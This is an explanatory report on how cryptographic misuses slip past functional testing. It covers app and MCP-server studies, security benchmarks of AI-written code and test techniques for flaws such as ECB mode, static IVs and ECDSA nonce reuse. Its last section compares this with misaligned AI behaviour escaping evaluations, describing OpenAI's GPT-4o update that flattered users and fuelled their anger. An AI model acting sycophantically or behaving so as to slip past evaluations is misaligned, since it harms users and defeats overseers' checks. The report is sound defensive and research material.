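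For certificate verification, Olaiya and Nadkarni (2025), in *From base cases to backdoors*, provide more recent figures. They collected 20,508 Android apps for controlling smart devices and looked for a method called checkServerTrusted, in which developers can write their own certificate check. The method should raise an error if the certificate is bad. They found 21,682 versions of it, and 7,417 of these (34.2%) were empty:

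```
void checkServerTrusted(certificates, type) { }
```

An empty method never raises an error, so it accepts every certificate. Another 1,632 versions checked the expiry date, but 62.5% of them checked nothing else, so an impostor's unexpired self-signed certificate would pass. In 63 cases, the method logged the certificates and then accepted them.

These figures count methods, so they don't mean that a third of the apps were vulnerable. One app can contain several versions of the method, some of which it may never use, and an app whose developers didn't write one uses Android's standard check.

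Olaiya and Nadkarni also found code that appears to select the secure GCM mode but really selects ECB. A simplified version looks like this:

```
s = "AES/GCM/NoPadding"
mode = (s[4] - 2) + s[5] + (s[6] - 11)
```

Counting from zero, characters 4 to 6 of the text are G, C and M. The code moves G back two letters to E, leaves C unchanged and moves M back eleven letters to B, so the mode is ECB. The paper reports 858 instances of this pattern and concludes that developers were hiding ECB from scanners and reviewers. That may be right, but the motive is hard to infer from the code, since software that scrambles an app to deter copying could produce similar results.

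### Servers that connect AI models to tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for AI models to use outside tools and data. A developer who wants to make a database available to a model, for example, writes an MCP server for it. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,403 of these servers and found cryptographic code in 720. Of those, 142 (19.7%) misused cryptography.

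Yan and colleagues checked all 142 by hand and confirmed every one. They also checked 100 servers that their tool had passed and found misuse in five. If the tool missed the same proportion among all the servers with cryptographic code, the true share would be about 24%.

The most common fault was encryption without a tag or other protection against tampering. One server provided encryption to AI assistants using DES, the weak predecessor of Triple DES, in ECB mode. An assistant that called it would get ciphertext that decrypts correctly and would pass the weakness on to whatever it was building.

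MCP servers also allow misuse that arises only when functions are combined. A server might offer one function that shortens a password to the length of a key and another that encrypts data with AES. If a user asks to encrypt a file with a password, the model may use the shortened password as the AES key, which makes the key easy to guess. A developer who tests each function separately would not find this problem.

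The figures of 88% for Android apps and about 20% for MCP servers come from studies that examined different software with different tools and rules, so the drop is not evidence that programmers have improved.

### Broken rules and exploitable flaws

All these counts are open to the objection that a broken rule is not necessarily a vulnerability. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined this objection in *Towards Precise Reporting of Cryptographic Misuses*. They ran two detection tools on 3,489 open-source Android apps and a third on 1,177 copies of the built-in software of routers and similar devices, then worked out by hand why the tools had raised particular alarms.

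Some alarms came from bugs in the tools. One app looked up Java's default key store type, stored the result ("jks") in a temporary variable, and later reused that variable for the user's password. The tool failed to distinguish the two values and reported "jks" as a hardcoded password.

Other alarms, which Chen and colleagues call "ineffectual true positives", were accurate but of no use to the developer. A program that implements GCM may safely call AES in ECB mode as a building block. The PDF standard requires some calls that the tools report as misuse, so a developer can't remove them without breaking compatibility.

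Chen and colleagues believe that overly strict rules inflated earlier counts too, including those of CryptoLint and CRYLOGGER. They can't say by how much, because they deliberately picked alarms that were frequent or looked wrong. So CryptoLint's 88% is best read as the share of apps that broke a rule, and the share that an attacker could exploit is probably smaller. This difference matters more for ECB, which has legitimate uses, than for an empty certificate check, which is hard to justify in any app.

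Detection tools also miss many misuses. Olaiya and Nadkarni tested six popular tools on 23 fairly basic ways of writing a misuse, and all six missed the same 12.

### Functional and security tests on the same program

Researchers who study AI-written code can choose the task, so they can prepare tests for it in advance. *CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) includes such tests for 119 short programming tasks in five languages, covering 31 entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws.

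For each task, the model receives a description of what a function should do, with no mention of security. Two test oracles then check the function it writes. The functional oracle compares the function's results with the expected ones. The security oracle runs the function on an input designed to trigger a particular weakness and checks the effects, including how long the program takes, which memory it reads and whether it damages any data.

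Peng and colleagues also wrote at least two solutions to each task themselves. One passes both the functional and the security tests, which proves that the task has a secure solution. The other passes every functional test but fails a security test, so each of the 119 tasks has a known insecure program that the functional tests can't detect.

Cannavale and colleagues later used these tests to define the functionality-security gap. Suppose a model writes *n* programs for a task, of which *p* pass the functional tests and *b* pass both sets. If a developer takes one program at random, the gap for that task is

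(*p* − *b*) / *n*,

and the model's gap is the average over all tasks. If 90 of 100 programs work and 65 are also secure, the gap is 0.25.

Researchers also calculate the gap for several attempts. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* programs out of *n*. The chance that at least one of *k* programs works is

func@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *p*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

because the fraction is the chance of choosing only programs that fail. Replacing *p* with *b* gives func-sec@*k*, the chance that at least one program is both working and secure. The gap is func@*k* − func-sec@*k*.

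The gap measured over many attempts can look reassuringly small even when nearly all the code is insecure. If only two of 100 programs pass both sets of tests, a random selection of 50 includes at least one of them about 75% of the time. Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026) object to such scores in *CIPHER* because developers can't reliably tell which program is secure without an expert. The figures below are for a single attempt.

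### The gap in 32 models

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, had 32 models each write 100 programs for each of the 119 tasks, 380,800 in total. They reused existing results for four older models. The models came from seven developers, with three successive releases from each. The table shows how the gap changed between the first and the newest flagship.

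| Developer | First model | Newest model | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.175 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.094 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax M2.1 | MiniMax M3 | −0.056 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | −0.050 |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5 | GLM 5.2 | −0.046 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.7 Code | −0.037 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.027 (could be chance) |

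Among the newest models tested, the gap ranged from 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so no developer had eliminated it. The study left out Claude and Llama, which Cannavale and colleagues had already covered, and it doesn't include GPT-6 or Gemini 4, so its figures don't describe the strongest models now available.

Google's models improved even though the gap barely changed. The share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%, and the share that were also secure rose by about as much, so the insecure share of working programs fell from roughly 45% to 30%. Passing a functional test is therefore better evidence of security than it was with the older model, though still weak evidence. The tests were public before most of these models came out, so some of the improvement may come from models seeing the tasks in training.

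Nearly every model failed to prevent log injection. If a program writes each message it receives to a log, one per line, an attacker can send a message containing a line break followed by a made-up entry, such as a record of an administrator logging in. The program only has to remove line breaks to prevent this, but the models' code usually logged the message unchanged. An ordinary test message has no line break, so the log looks right.

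Newer models also introduced weaknesses that older ones had avoided. In one task, a program searches a text for a term that the user supplies. Earlier models wrote a plain search. The newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the term as a regular expression, a pattern that allows more flexible searches, so an attacker can supply one that takes an enormous time to process. The risk also varied by programming language, most of all when programs checked digital signatures.

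### Larger tasks and coding agents

CWEval's tasks need only about ten lines of code. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 186 larger tasks from real open-source projects, where a typical solution changes about 175 lines. ("Vibe coding" means letting an agent write software with little supervision.) SWE-Agent with the model Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code most often, for 57% of the tasks. Its code was both working and secure for only 11.8% of the tasks, so 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure.

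The tasks in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* were unusually risky because they were all features for which human programmers had originally written vulnerable code. The 79.3% figure is therefore not an estimate for everyday programming, and it can't show whether agents do worse than people, since the people's original code was vulnerable on every task. Claude 4 Sonnet is also well behind current models.

*DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models and agents on 307 tasks described only in ordinary language. It reports how many programs passed all the functional tests, all the security tests, and both. For comparison with the number that passed both, the last column of this table shows how many would do so if the functional and security results were unrelated.

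| Python programs by | Functional | Security | Both | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.6% | 34.5% | 14.8% | 13.3% |
| Codex, an agent, with GPT-5.4 | 46.7% | 50.7% | 24.3% | 23.7% |

The last two columns are almost the same, so you can infer very little about whether a program is secure from the fact that it works. One reason is that a program that does nothing useful can pass a security test, because there is nothing to attack. For GPT-5, the relationship between working and being secure was somewhat stronger in C++ and JavaScript.

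Patir and colleagues also give an example in which even the right test input doesn't expose the flaw. Two programs receive a malicious file path, and both return nothing and exit normally. One rejects the path immediately. The other tries to open the file before failing, so it might have leaked the file under different conditions. This difference appears in a record of what each program did, but not in their outputs.

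### Cryptographic code

Most of the weaknesses in these studies are unrelated to encryption. Manolov and colleagues tested cryptography specifically by asking seven models to write Python code for 150 tasks, such as encrypting a message and storing it. When the request didn't mention security, 74.2% of the programs had at least one vulnerability. The list of 58 vulnerability types included static IVs, hardcoded keys and skipped certificate checks.

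This figure probably overstates how often models commit the four misuses. The most common vulnerabilities were authentication failures, which include encrypting data without a tag. A program that used CBC mode with a secret key and a fresh random IV but no tag would therefore count as vulnerable. Manolov and colleagues also didn't run the code, so they can't say how many of the vulnerable programs worked. They used another model, GPT-4o, to look for the vulnerabilities, and it was right in about 86% of the cases they checked by hand.

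### What changes when the prompt mentions security

A developer could simply ask for secure code. The clearest results come from BaxBench, a set of 28 web applications that models write in various languages and frameworks. Its creators run functional tests on each program and then attack it. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, lists their published results for Claude Opus 4.5 with three prompts:

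| Prompt | Works | Works and is secure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 86.2% | 56.1% | 0.30 |
| "Follow security best practices" | 84.7% | 66.1% | 0.19 |
| Names the weaknesses that the tests check | 80.9% | 68.6% | 0.12 |

The general reminder produced about four fifths of the gain in secure programs, and naming the weaknesses added little more. The gap narrowed partly because some programs no longer worked. The model could evidently avoid many of the flaws but didn't unless the prompt mentioned security.

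Reminders helped less in the other studies. Zhao and colleagues found that hints about the weakness raised the share of secure solutions by only about three percentage points, while the share of working ones fell by up to seven. In the cryptography study, detailed security instructions lowered the share of vulnerable programs only from 74.2% to 71.7%. Manolov and colleagues noticed that models often fixed the weakness named in the prompt but left others in place. This helps explain the difference from BaxBench, where the most specific prompt names exactly the weaknesses being tested. BaxBench calls that prompt unrealistic because a developer would have to foresee every flaw.

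Farinha gave models a list of security requirements from a tool he had built. In one run, the share of working programs that resisted every attack rose from 65% to 86%. But the number of working programs fell from 26 to 21, so the number that both worked and resisted every attack rose only from 17 to 18.

Some of the lost programs failed because they were stricter than the functional tests allowed. One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used "pass1". Another would not start with the short secret that the test supplied.

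### Errors in the security tests

Security test results can also be wrong. DualGauge uses a language model to judge the results, and Farinha found several false passes when he examined its verdicts on 59 tasks. In two tasks, the program had not run properly, but the model read the code and passed it on every security test. In another, the test checked whether a program would reject a request for the 10^15th Fibonacci number. The program ran until the system stopped it after 60 seconds, and the model passed it. A program that hashed passwords with a fixed salt, as its task specified, also passed every security test.

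The judge also made errors in the other direction, such as failing one program and passing an identical one. Patir and colleagues compared their judge with human reviewers and found that it was slightly more likely to fail a secure program than to pass an insecure one. The false passes therefore don't undermine their overall result, but they make any single verdict less reliable.

Even an accurate security test covers only the attacks its designers included. BaxBench runs one to four security tests on each application and checks for 13 types of weakness in all. Programs these studies count as secure may have other flaws, so the true gap could be larger than the measured one.

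## Which tests reveal these misuses, and which flaws escape testing from outside?

A tester who knows what to look for can expose each of the four misuses with a few lines of code. Some other flaws appear only with an unusual input that the tester has to think of. The hardest flaws to find produce output that looks right until someone guesses how it might be wrong. The table lists the flaws from easiest to hardest to test for.

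| Flaw | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| ECB mode | One message with two equal blocks |
| Static IV | The same message, encrypted twice |
| Hardcoded key | Two installations of the program |
| Skipped certificate verification | A test server with false certificates |
| Apple's "goto fail" | A server that signs with the wrong key, or a test of the faulty function on its own |
| Java's all-zero signature | One particular bad signature |
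| Weak keys from Debian and Infineon | A theory of how the keys are weak |

### Four short tests

To find ECB mode, encrypt two equal blocks and check that the ciphertext doesn't repeat:

```
c = encrypt("A" * 32)
for i in 0 to length(c) - 32:
    assert c[i : i+16] != c[i+16 : i+32]
```

The message is 32 copies of the letter A, which fill two AES blocks. The loop compares neighbouring 16-byte stretches at every position because programs often put something in front of the ciphertext. The ten-line program in the discussion of code coverage put the letter "E" before its ECB output, which shifts every block by one byte. A test that compared only the first 16 bytes with the next 16 would almost certainly miss the repeated block. That program also switched to CBC for texts longer than 32 characters, so it would pass the test if the message were longer. A program that used ECB but compressed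 its messages first would also pass, since 32 equal letters shrink to a few bytes.

The test for a static IV takes one line:

```
assert encrypt(message) != encrypt(message)
```

Encrypting the same message twice with the same key and comparing the outputs reveals both static IVs and ECB. If the program attaches a timestamp to its output, the tester should compare only the encrypted parts, because the timestamps would make the outputs differ even with a static IV. The test misses IVs that change predictably, like those in TLS 1.0. It also misses a counter that returns to zero whenever the program restarts, unless the tester restarts the program between the two encryptions. Random IVs that are too short are harder to catch, because two messages almost never share one. With 4-byte IVs, a repeat becomes more likely than not after about 77,000 messages.

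Comparing two runs exposes a similar fault in digital signatures. Steinbach, Großschädl and Rønne, in *Hard-to-Find Bugs in Public-Key Cryptographic Software*, describe how this fault cost Sony control over which programs could run on its PlayStation 3. ECDSA, a common signature scheme, signs a message with a private key *d* and a secret number *k*, which should be fresh for each signature. The signature consists of two numbers. The first, *r*, depends only on *k*. If *h* is the hash of the message, the second is

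*s* = (*h* + *d*·*r*) / *k*,

calculated in a special arithmetic on whole numbers below a large prime. Sony's software reused *k*. Two of its signatures therefore had the same *r*, and subtracting one *s* from the other removes the private key:

*s*₁ − *s*₂ = (*h*₁ − *h*₂) / *k*, so *k* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂).

Anyone who knows *k* can calculate *d* = (*s*₁·*k* − *h*₁) / *r* and sign any program as Sony. All of Sony's signatures were valid, so checking them one at a time did not reveal the fault. A tester could have found it by signing two different messages and comparing the values of *r*.

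For a hardcoded key, encrypt on one installation and try to decrypt on another:

```
a = new_installation()
b = new_installation()
c = a.encrypt(message)
assert b.decrypt(c) != message    # an error also counts as a pass
```

A vendor can run this test more easily than a customer, who usually has only one copy. The test raises a false alarm when installations are meant to share a key, as servers behind one website may. It misses keys that differ between copies but that an attacker can work out, for instance from a serial number printed on each device.

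Certificate verification needs a test server that can present different certificates:

```
for cert in [self_signed, wrong_name, expired]:
    assert client.connect(test_server(cert)) is refused
assert client.connect(test_server(valid)) succeeds
```

The last line is needed because a client with no network connection would pass the three negative tests. To obtain the valid certificate, the tester can create a private certificate authority and make the test device trust it. The same authority must sign the certificate that has the wrong name. Otherwise the client may reject that certificate because its chain is untrusted, and the test would pass even if the client never compared names.

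An app may open some connections through a different library, such as one that shows advertisements, and each of these needs its own test. Developers should also run the test on the version they release, in case they forgot to restore a check they had disabled.

### Could a test have caught "goto fail"?

Apple's software would have passed the certificate test because it checked certificates properly and failed only in checking the server's signature. The bug reached customers in September 2012, and Apple fixed it 17 months later. In *Goto Fail, Heartbleed, and Unit Testing Culture* (2014), Mike Bland, a former Google programmer, argued that ordinary unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, could have caught it, and he wrote such tests to demonstrate this.

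The faulty part of Apple's function computes a hash in five steps, each of which can return an error. Bland moved these steps into a function of their own and wrote six tests for it. One test checks that the function returns success when every step succeeds. Each of the others makes a different step fail and checks that the function returns that step's error. The extra line in Apple's code skips the fifth step, so five of the six tests still pass. The test that makes the fifth step fail exposes the bug, because that step never runs and the function returns success instead of the error.

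Langley was less optimistic. He wrote on his blog, ImperialViolet, that a test could have caught the bug but would have been difficult, because the fault lies deep in the exchange that opens a connection. The outside test he had in mind needs a separate TLS program that can send deliberately invalid messages. Chromium, the project that develops the code behind Google's Chrome browser, had such a program, but Langley couldn't recall a test for this case.

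Bland's tests are easier to write because they don't involve a network, but they cover only the hash and never include a false signature. If Apple's extra line had come just after the five steps, it would have skipped the signature check, and all six tests would still have passed.

Every connection to an honest server that reached this code ran the second "goto", and nothing visibly failed. Yet in a comment on another article by Bland in the software engineering magazine ACM Queue (2014), Bob Binder argued that any tests that ran every line would have reached that "goto" and presumably caused a visible failure. A coverage report would have helped only by showing that the signature check was skipped.

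A programmer reading the code could have found the case in which the fifth step fails, because the code has five steps and each can produce an error. Bland concedes, though, that his tests may look like hindsight. He considers it arguably more important to test what code must not do than what it should do. His method works well for checks that a programmer has written. If the programmer forgot a check, there is no step to make fail, and the tester has to learn about the bad input from somewhere else.

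### Collections of bad inputs

Brubaker, Jana and colleagues, in *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations*, generated the bad inputs automatically. They collected 243,246 real certificates from the internet, broke them into parts, and randomly recombined these with some artificial parts to make 8,127,600 "frankencerts". Software can read them all as certificates, but many break the rules for valid certificates. By comparison, their slides list between 9 and 54 certificates each in the test suites of six security libraries, most of them merely well-formed.

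Nobody can decide by hand which of eight million certificates a library should accept, so Brubaker and colleagues gave each certificate to eight libraries and looked for disagreements. If one library accepts a certificate and another rejects it, at least one of them is probably wrong, although the standard sometimes leaves the decision open. The researchers found 208 kinds of disagreement, which they traced to 15 causes. This method can't find a mistake that all eight libraries share.

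A mix-up between two settings made the GnuTLS library accept an outdated type of certificate from anyone acting as a certificate authority, when it should have accepted only those stored on the user's machine. An attacker could use this to impersonate any website. None of the real certificates in the collection triggered the bug, so a test with ordinary certificates, however many, would have missed it.

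Wycheproof takes another approach and collects test inputs from known attacks. C2SP, the group that hosts it, says it also covers inconsistencies in specifications and other bugs. Google started the project, according to Trail of Bits' *wycheproof*, and volunteers now maintain it. C2SP also hosts x509-limbo, a set of tests for certificate chains.

A flaw in Java shows the value of such a collection. To verify an ECDSA signature (*r*, *s*), a program divides both the message's hash *h* and *r* by *s*. It uses the two results and the signer's public key to calculate a point on a curve, then accepts the signature if the point's first coordinate equals *r*. An attacker can send *r* = 0 and *s* = 0. Division by zero is impossible, but a common method of division in this arithmetic returns 0 instead of an error. Both results are then 0, and the calculation gives the point that acts as zero in the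 curve's arithmetic. If the program records that point's coordinate as 0, it matches *r*. The result doesn't depend on the message or the public key, so the same signature works for every message and every signer.

The rules for ECDSA therefore require a program to reject zeros before doing anything else. Feisty Duck's *Two zeros bypass Java's ECDSA signature check* explains that Java lost this protection in version 15, when Java code replaced the older C++ code. Neil Madden, who discovered the flaw, compared the all-zero signature to a blank ID card, as quoted in *Java Cryptography Implementation Mistake Allows Digital-Signature Forgeries* (2022), a post on Schneier's blog. Oracle, the company behind Java, fixed the flaw in April 2022.

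Java's signature check would have passed the usual tests because it accepted genuine signatures and would have rejected one with a changed byte. Two random 256-bit numbers are both zero about once in 2^512 tries, so random testing had almost no chance of producing the all-zero signature.

Wycheproof already had a test that would have caught the flaw, as Madden pointed out. Somebody had thought of the bad input years earlier, so the developers of the new code needed only to run the test. In *CVE-2022-21449*, a message to the mailing list of Java's open-source project, Eckenfels (2022) suggested adding Wycheproof's cases to the project's own tests.

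Wycheproof is much less useful for detecting the four misuses. Each of its encryption tests supplies a key and an IV and checks the library's result, so the tests can't show where an application gets its own key and IV. An app with a hardcoded key and a static IV may use a library that passes every test.

Language models may make it easier to invent new bad inputs. Kozyreva and Hoque (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5*, studied an older signature format with a strict layout that programs often fail to check fully. They wrote down the format's rules and had software change them in 1,500 ways, for example by deleting a field or reversing a condition. GPT-5-nano, a small model from 2025, then wrote a script for each altered set of rules, and each script produced 20 test signatures.

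The resulting 30,000 signatures reproduced 10 of 13 known kinds of fault across 48 versions of cryptographic software, including all five that allow forgery. They also revealed one previously unreported discrepancy. This worked even though only 17.5% of the scripts followed the altered rules correctly (99.8% ran). A more capable model would probably do better. Kozyreva and Hoque also had something testers often lack, a formally verified program from an earlier project that could determine which signatures were valid.

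### Reading the code

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it, so it doesn't depend on a tester finding the right input. It can also find a hardcoded key in a single copy of a program, because the key is in the code.

A compiler, which translates code into a runnable program, can sometimes do this kind of analysis too. Code that can never run, such as Apple's skipped signature check, should be easy to spot. But when Langley gave two popular compilers a short program with the same fault, neither warned him, even with the option that supposedly turns on all warnings. One of them, Clang, had a warning for unreachable code, but that option didn't include it.

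Specialised detectors look for misused cryptography. To find out what nine of them overlook, the researchers behind *Why Crypto-detectors Fail* inserted 20,303 misuses into working programs. On average, a detector missed 7,540 of these, or 37%. The researchers examined a random sample of the misses and found 19 different flaws in the detectors. Some were very simple:

- CryptoGuard recognised the outdated cipher DES by its name in capitals but missed "des", which Java treats as the same cipher.
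- Two detectors missed "DES" if the program first stored the name in a variable.
- Two others didn't report a program that asked for "AES" without naming a mode, although Java then uses ECB.
- Several accepted a certificate check that raises an error only under a condition that can never be true.

CryptoGuard also skipped any code whose package name ended in "android", which included all of the password manager LastPass. A developer who ran it on such an app would have received a clean report on code it hadn't examined. The researchers sent corrections for this fault and the one with "des", and CryptoGuard's developers adopted them.

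Some makers of detectors objected that real programmers don't write the stranger variations. Olaiya and Nadkarni later found some in real apps. In ten apps, the Java code fetched the name of the cipher from a separate file of machine code, where a detector for Java wouldn't find it. Six of the ten got ECB mode this way.

Detectors also disagree with each other. Andersson and Monperrus (2026), in *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go*, ran four of them on 328 open-source Go projects. The detectors made 7,473 reports about 6,152 places in the code, and all four agreed on only 1.3% of those places, partly because they look for different things. Only Gopher reported hardcoded keys (44 of them), and only Gopher and Gosec reported static or predictable IVs (16 in total). Unsafe TLS settings allow a fairer comparison because all four detectors look for them, but they still agreed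 on only 80 of 1,391 places, or about 6%.

Here is how many times each one reported an unsafe source of random numbers in the same collection of projects:

| Detector | Reports |
|---|---|
| Gosec | 2,517 |
| Snyk Code | 17 |
| CodeQL | 14 |
| Gopher | 0 |

Many of the 7,473 reports are false alarms, so the total is not a count of real misuses. Andersson and Monperrus had no list of correct answers and checked only small samples by hand. They checked five of the 80 TLS reports on which all the detectors agreed, and all five were correct. They also checked five of Gosec's own TLS findings, and three were false alarms. Agreement between detectors is therefore a good sign, but a developer who acted only on agreed reports would have ignored every report of a hardcoded key.

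### Libraries that turn a misuse into an error

Library designers can make some misuses fail an ordinary functional test. Santos de Moura and colleagues found an example in their October 2026 study of AI-written code. Some tasks asked for a function that checks a signed token, a short piece of data that a website might use to recognise a logged-in user. Of the programs that worked, 73% in Go and 71% in C failed the security test, compared with 4% in Python.

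The difference came from the libraries. Each token includes the name of the algorithm used to sign it, and a secure program should accept only the algorithm it expects. The insecure Go and C programs checked the signature with the right key but accepted any of several related algorithms. Python's library won't decode a token unless the programmer specifies an algorithm, so almost every Python program specified one.

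If a Python programmer leaves the algorithm out, even a genuine token causes an error, so the first functional test fails and the programmer has to fix the omission before the program works. In Go, the same omission has no effect on genuine tokens.

This result comes from very few tasks, and the fault is milder than skipping the signature check, because an attacker without the key still can't simply invent a token. But the same pattern appeared elsewhere in the study, when programs loaded data in a format called YAML. Of the working Python programs, 80% were insecure, because most used an unsafe loader that the task had supplied. None of the working JavaScript programs were, because their YAML library is safe by default.

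Making a setting compulsory forces the programmer to choose a value but doesn't ensure that the value is safe. After the change to pyaes, a program that supplies no IV in CBC mode stops with an error, but the programmer can avoid the error by supplying 16 zeros. A library that generates a fresh random IV itself and stores it with the ciphertext would prevent this mistake, since the programmer wouldn't have to choose one.

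### Keys that look random

In 2006, a maintainer of Debian, a widely used Linux operating system, disabled two lines of code in Debian's copy of OpenSSL, the library that generated many of its cryptographic keys. OpenSSL produces keys with a random number generator that starts from an unpredictable value called a seed. Steinbach and colleagues explain that after this change, only the process ID, a number the operating system gives each running program, still varied in the seed. That left 15 bits, or 32,768 possibilities. An attacker could generate all the keys of a given type in advance and try each one. The fault was discovered in 2008.

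The keys worked, and each looked random because the generator thoroughly scrambled even a poor seed. Most of the tests above would have missed the flaw. Two installations would usually have produced different keys, since a pair matches only about once in 32,768 tries.

A tester who suspected that keys might repeat could have found the fault in an afternoon. If the process IDs are spread evenly, about 213 keys give a 50% chance that two match. Without that suspicion, testers had little reason to generate hundreds of keys and compare them.

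A more recent fault affects the instruction that supplies random values for seeds on AMD's Zen 5 processors. According to Steinbach and colleagues, under certain conditions the instruction returns zero too often while still reporting success. Checking for errors therefore doesn't reveal the fault, and a single zero doesn't prove it, because a working generator occasionally returns zero too. A tester has to collect many values and count the zeros.

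Comparing keys would not have exposed ROCA, a flaw in chips from the German manufacturer Infineon. Many of these chips had passed formal security certification, and governments and companies used them in identity cards and other security devices. The chips generated keys for RSA, a system in which the public key contains the product *N* of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who works out the primes can calculate the private key.

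In 2017, a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic reported that Infineon's software chose only primes of the form

*p* = *k*·*M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*),

where *M* is a fixed product of many small primes, "mod *M*" means the remainder after division by *M*, and *k* and *a* vary from key to key. There are so many such primes that two chips would practically never produce the same one. But the pattern gives an attacker a large amount of information about each prime, enough to make many of the private keys feasible to calculate.

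The pattern is also visible in the public key. If the second prime uses the exponent *b*, multiplying the two primes gives

*N* mod *M* = 65537^(*a*+*b*) mod *M*.

The remainder is therefore always a power of 65537 (mod *M*), which almost never happens with properly random primes. A computer can check this in a fraction of a second without access to the chip. Before anyone knew the pattern, a tester could have encrypted and decrypted with these keys indefinitely, or checked millions of them for repeats, and found nothing wrong.

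Some weaknesses would escape even a tester who suspected them. Suppose a manufacturer puts a different secret seed in every chip, keeps a copy, and generates the keys from the seed with a cryptographically secure generator. By definition, nobody without the seed can feasibly distinguish its output from true randomness, however many keys they collect. The manufacturer could still recreate every key. Someone would have to inspect the chip's design or the manufacturer's records to discover this.

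A formal proof covers every possible input, which no set of tests can do, but it establishes only the property being proved. One can easily prove that the do-nothing cipher returns every message intact. Steinbach and colleagues note that even a fully correct program can leak its key through small differences in its running time, so proving that its results are correct doesn't rule out such a leak. Someone could also have soundly proved that Debian's software turned every seed into a valid key, even though only 32,768 seeds were possible.

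## Do AI systems with misaligned behaviour pass tests of intended function in the same way?

An AI model can do its tasks well and still behave in ways that its developers and users don't intend, for instance by flattering people or attacking computers outside its assignment. Researchers call such behaviour misaligned. In several well-documented cases, it got through evaluations, as tests of AI models are usually called, because of the same three gaps that let misused encryption pass functional tests. These cases concern how the model itself acts, not the insecure code that models sometimes write.

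| What the test leaves out | Misused security mechanism | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| The revealing input | The program never meets a false certificate | The model never meets the situation in which it misbehaves |
| A check on the output | Nobody looks for equal blocks in the ciphertext | Nobody checks whether a popular answer is flattery |
| A comparison | Nobody compares the IVs of two messages | Nobody compares how the model acts when it expects different rewards |

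A program with no certificate check accepts every false certificate, but an AI model may misbehave in only some runs of the same scenario. Evaluators therefore run each scenario many times and report the percentage of runs in which the model misbehaves.

### Yudkowsky's link between security and alignment

In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), connected computer security with AI alignment in two fictional dialogues between a security professional and a philanthropist. The first, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, takes the term "security mindset" from Schneier. It contrasts inputs chosen by an adversary with random inputs, which would not make the dialogue's imagined program misbehave before the end of the universe.

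Yudkowsky adds that the adversary matters less than optimization, meaning any process that systematically selects for particular outcomes. Such a process can push a system into states its designers never imagined. The argument is therefore relevant to AI even when nobody is attacking, because training is itself a search for behaviour that scores well.

His most direct remarks on testing are in the second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. The security professional says that teams very often fix all the bugs that ordinary testing reveals, then ship a product with holes that appear only under attack. But she accepts that ordinary methods are adequate for ordinary bugs, and that fixing problems as they appear can be the right choice for software that can't do much damage.

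The first dialogue discusses AI only in a short aside about design. Yudkowsky argues that if an AI system might improve itself overnight, its programmers should make it stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for approval, rather than rely on a guess about how fast it could improve. He doesn't predict how a misaligned model would score in evaluations, and he reports no experiments. Most of the evidence on that question comes from AI companies' later accounts of their own models.

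### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, pleasing users even when that was bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

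Before the release, OpenAI had examined the update in several ways, three of which bear on the model's everyday behaviour:

| Test | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on prepared tasks in areas such as maths, coding and chat | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage | Users seemed to like the model |
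| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model came across in conversation | Some felt that it was slightly off |

OpenAI also ran safety evaluations that could block a release, but these mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. The expert testers didn't name it either, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against good scores and released the update because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

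The trial users were presumably getting sycophantic answers, so evidence of the problem existed before the release. The fault was in the test oracle, which was whether people liked the answers. This oracle was in one respect worse than a round-trip test, because flattery can raise a model's rating, while repeated blocks in the ciphertext don't affect whether decryption succeeds.

OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training signals for this update, so it used similar ratings to train the model and then to evaluate it. Traefik's automated test had a comparable weakness, because its expected value repeated the mistake in the code.

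The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy by weakening the main training signal that had limited it. Testing each change separately would not have revealed this, just as testing each function of an MCP server separately doesn't reveal a weak combination of functions.

The problem became clear within two days of the update's full public release, partly through user feedback. All of the encryption flaws took much longer to notice, since users never look at ciphertext the way they read a flattering answer. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committing to block releases over behavioural problems, even when user trials look good.

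### Obstacles that a model doesn't mention

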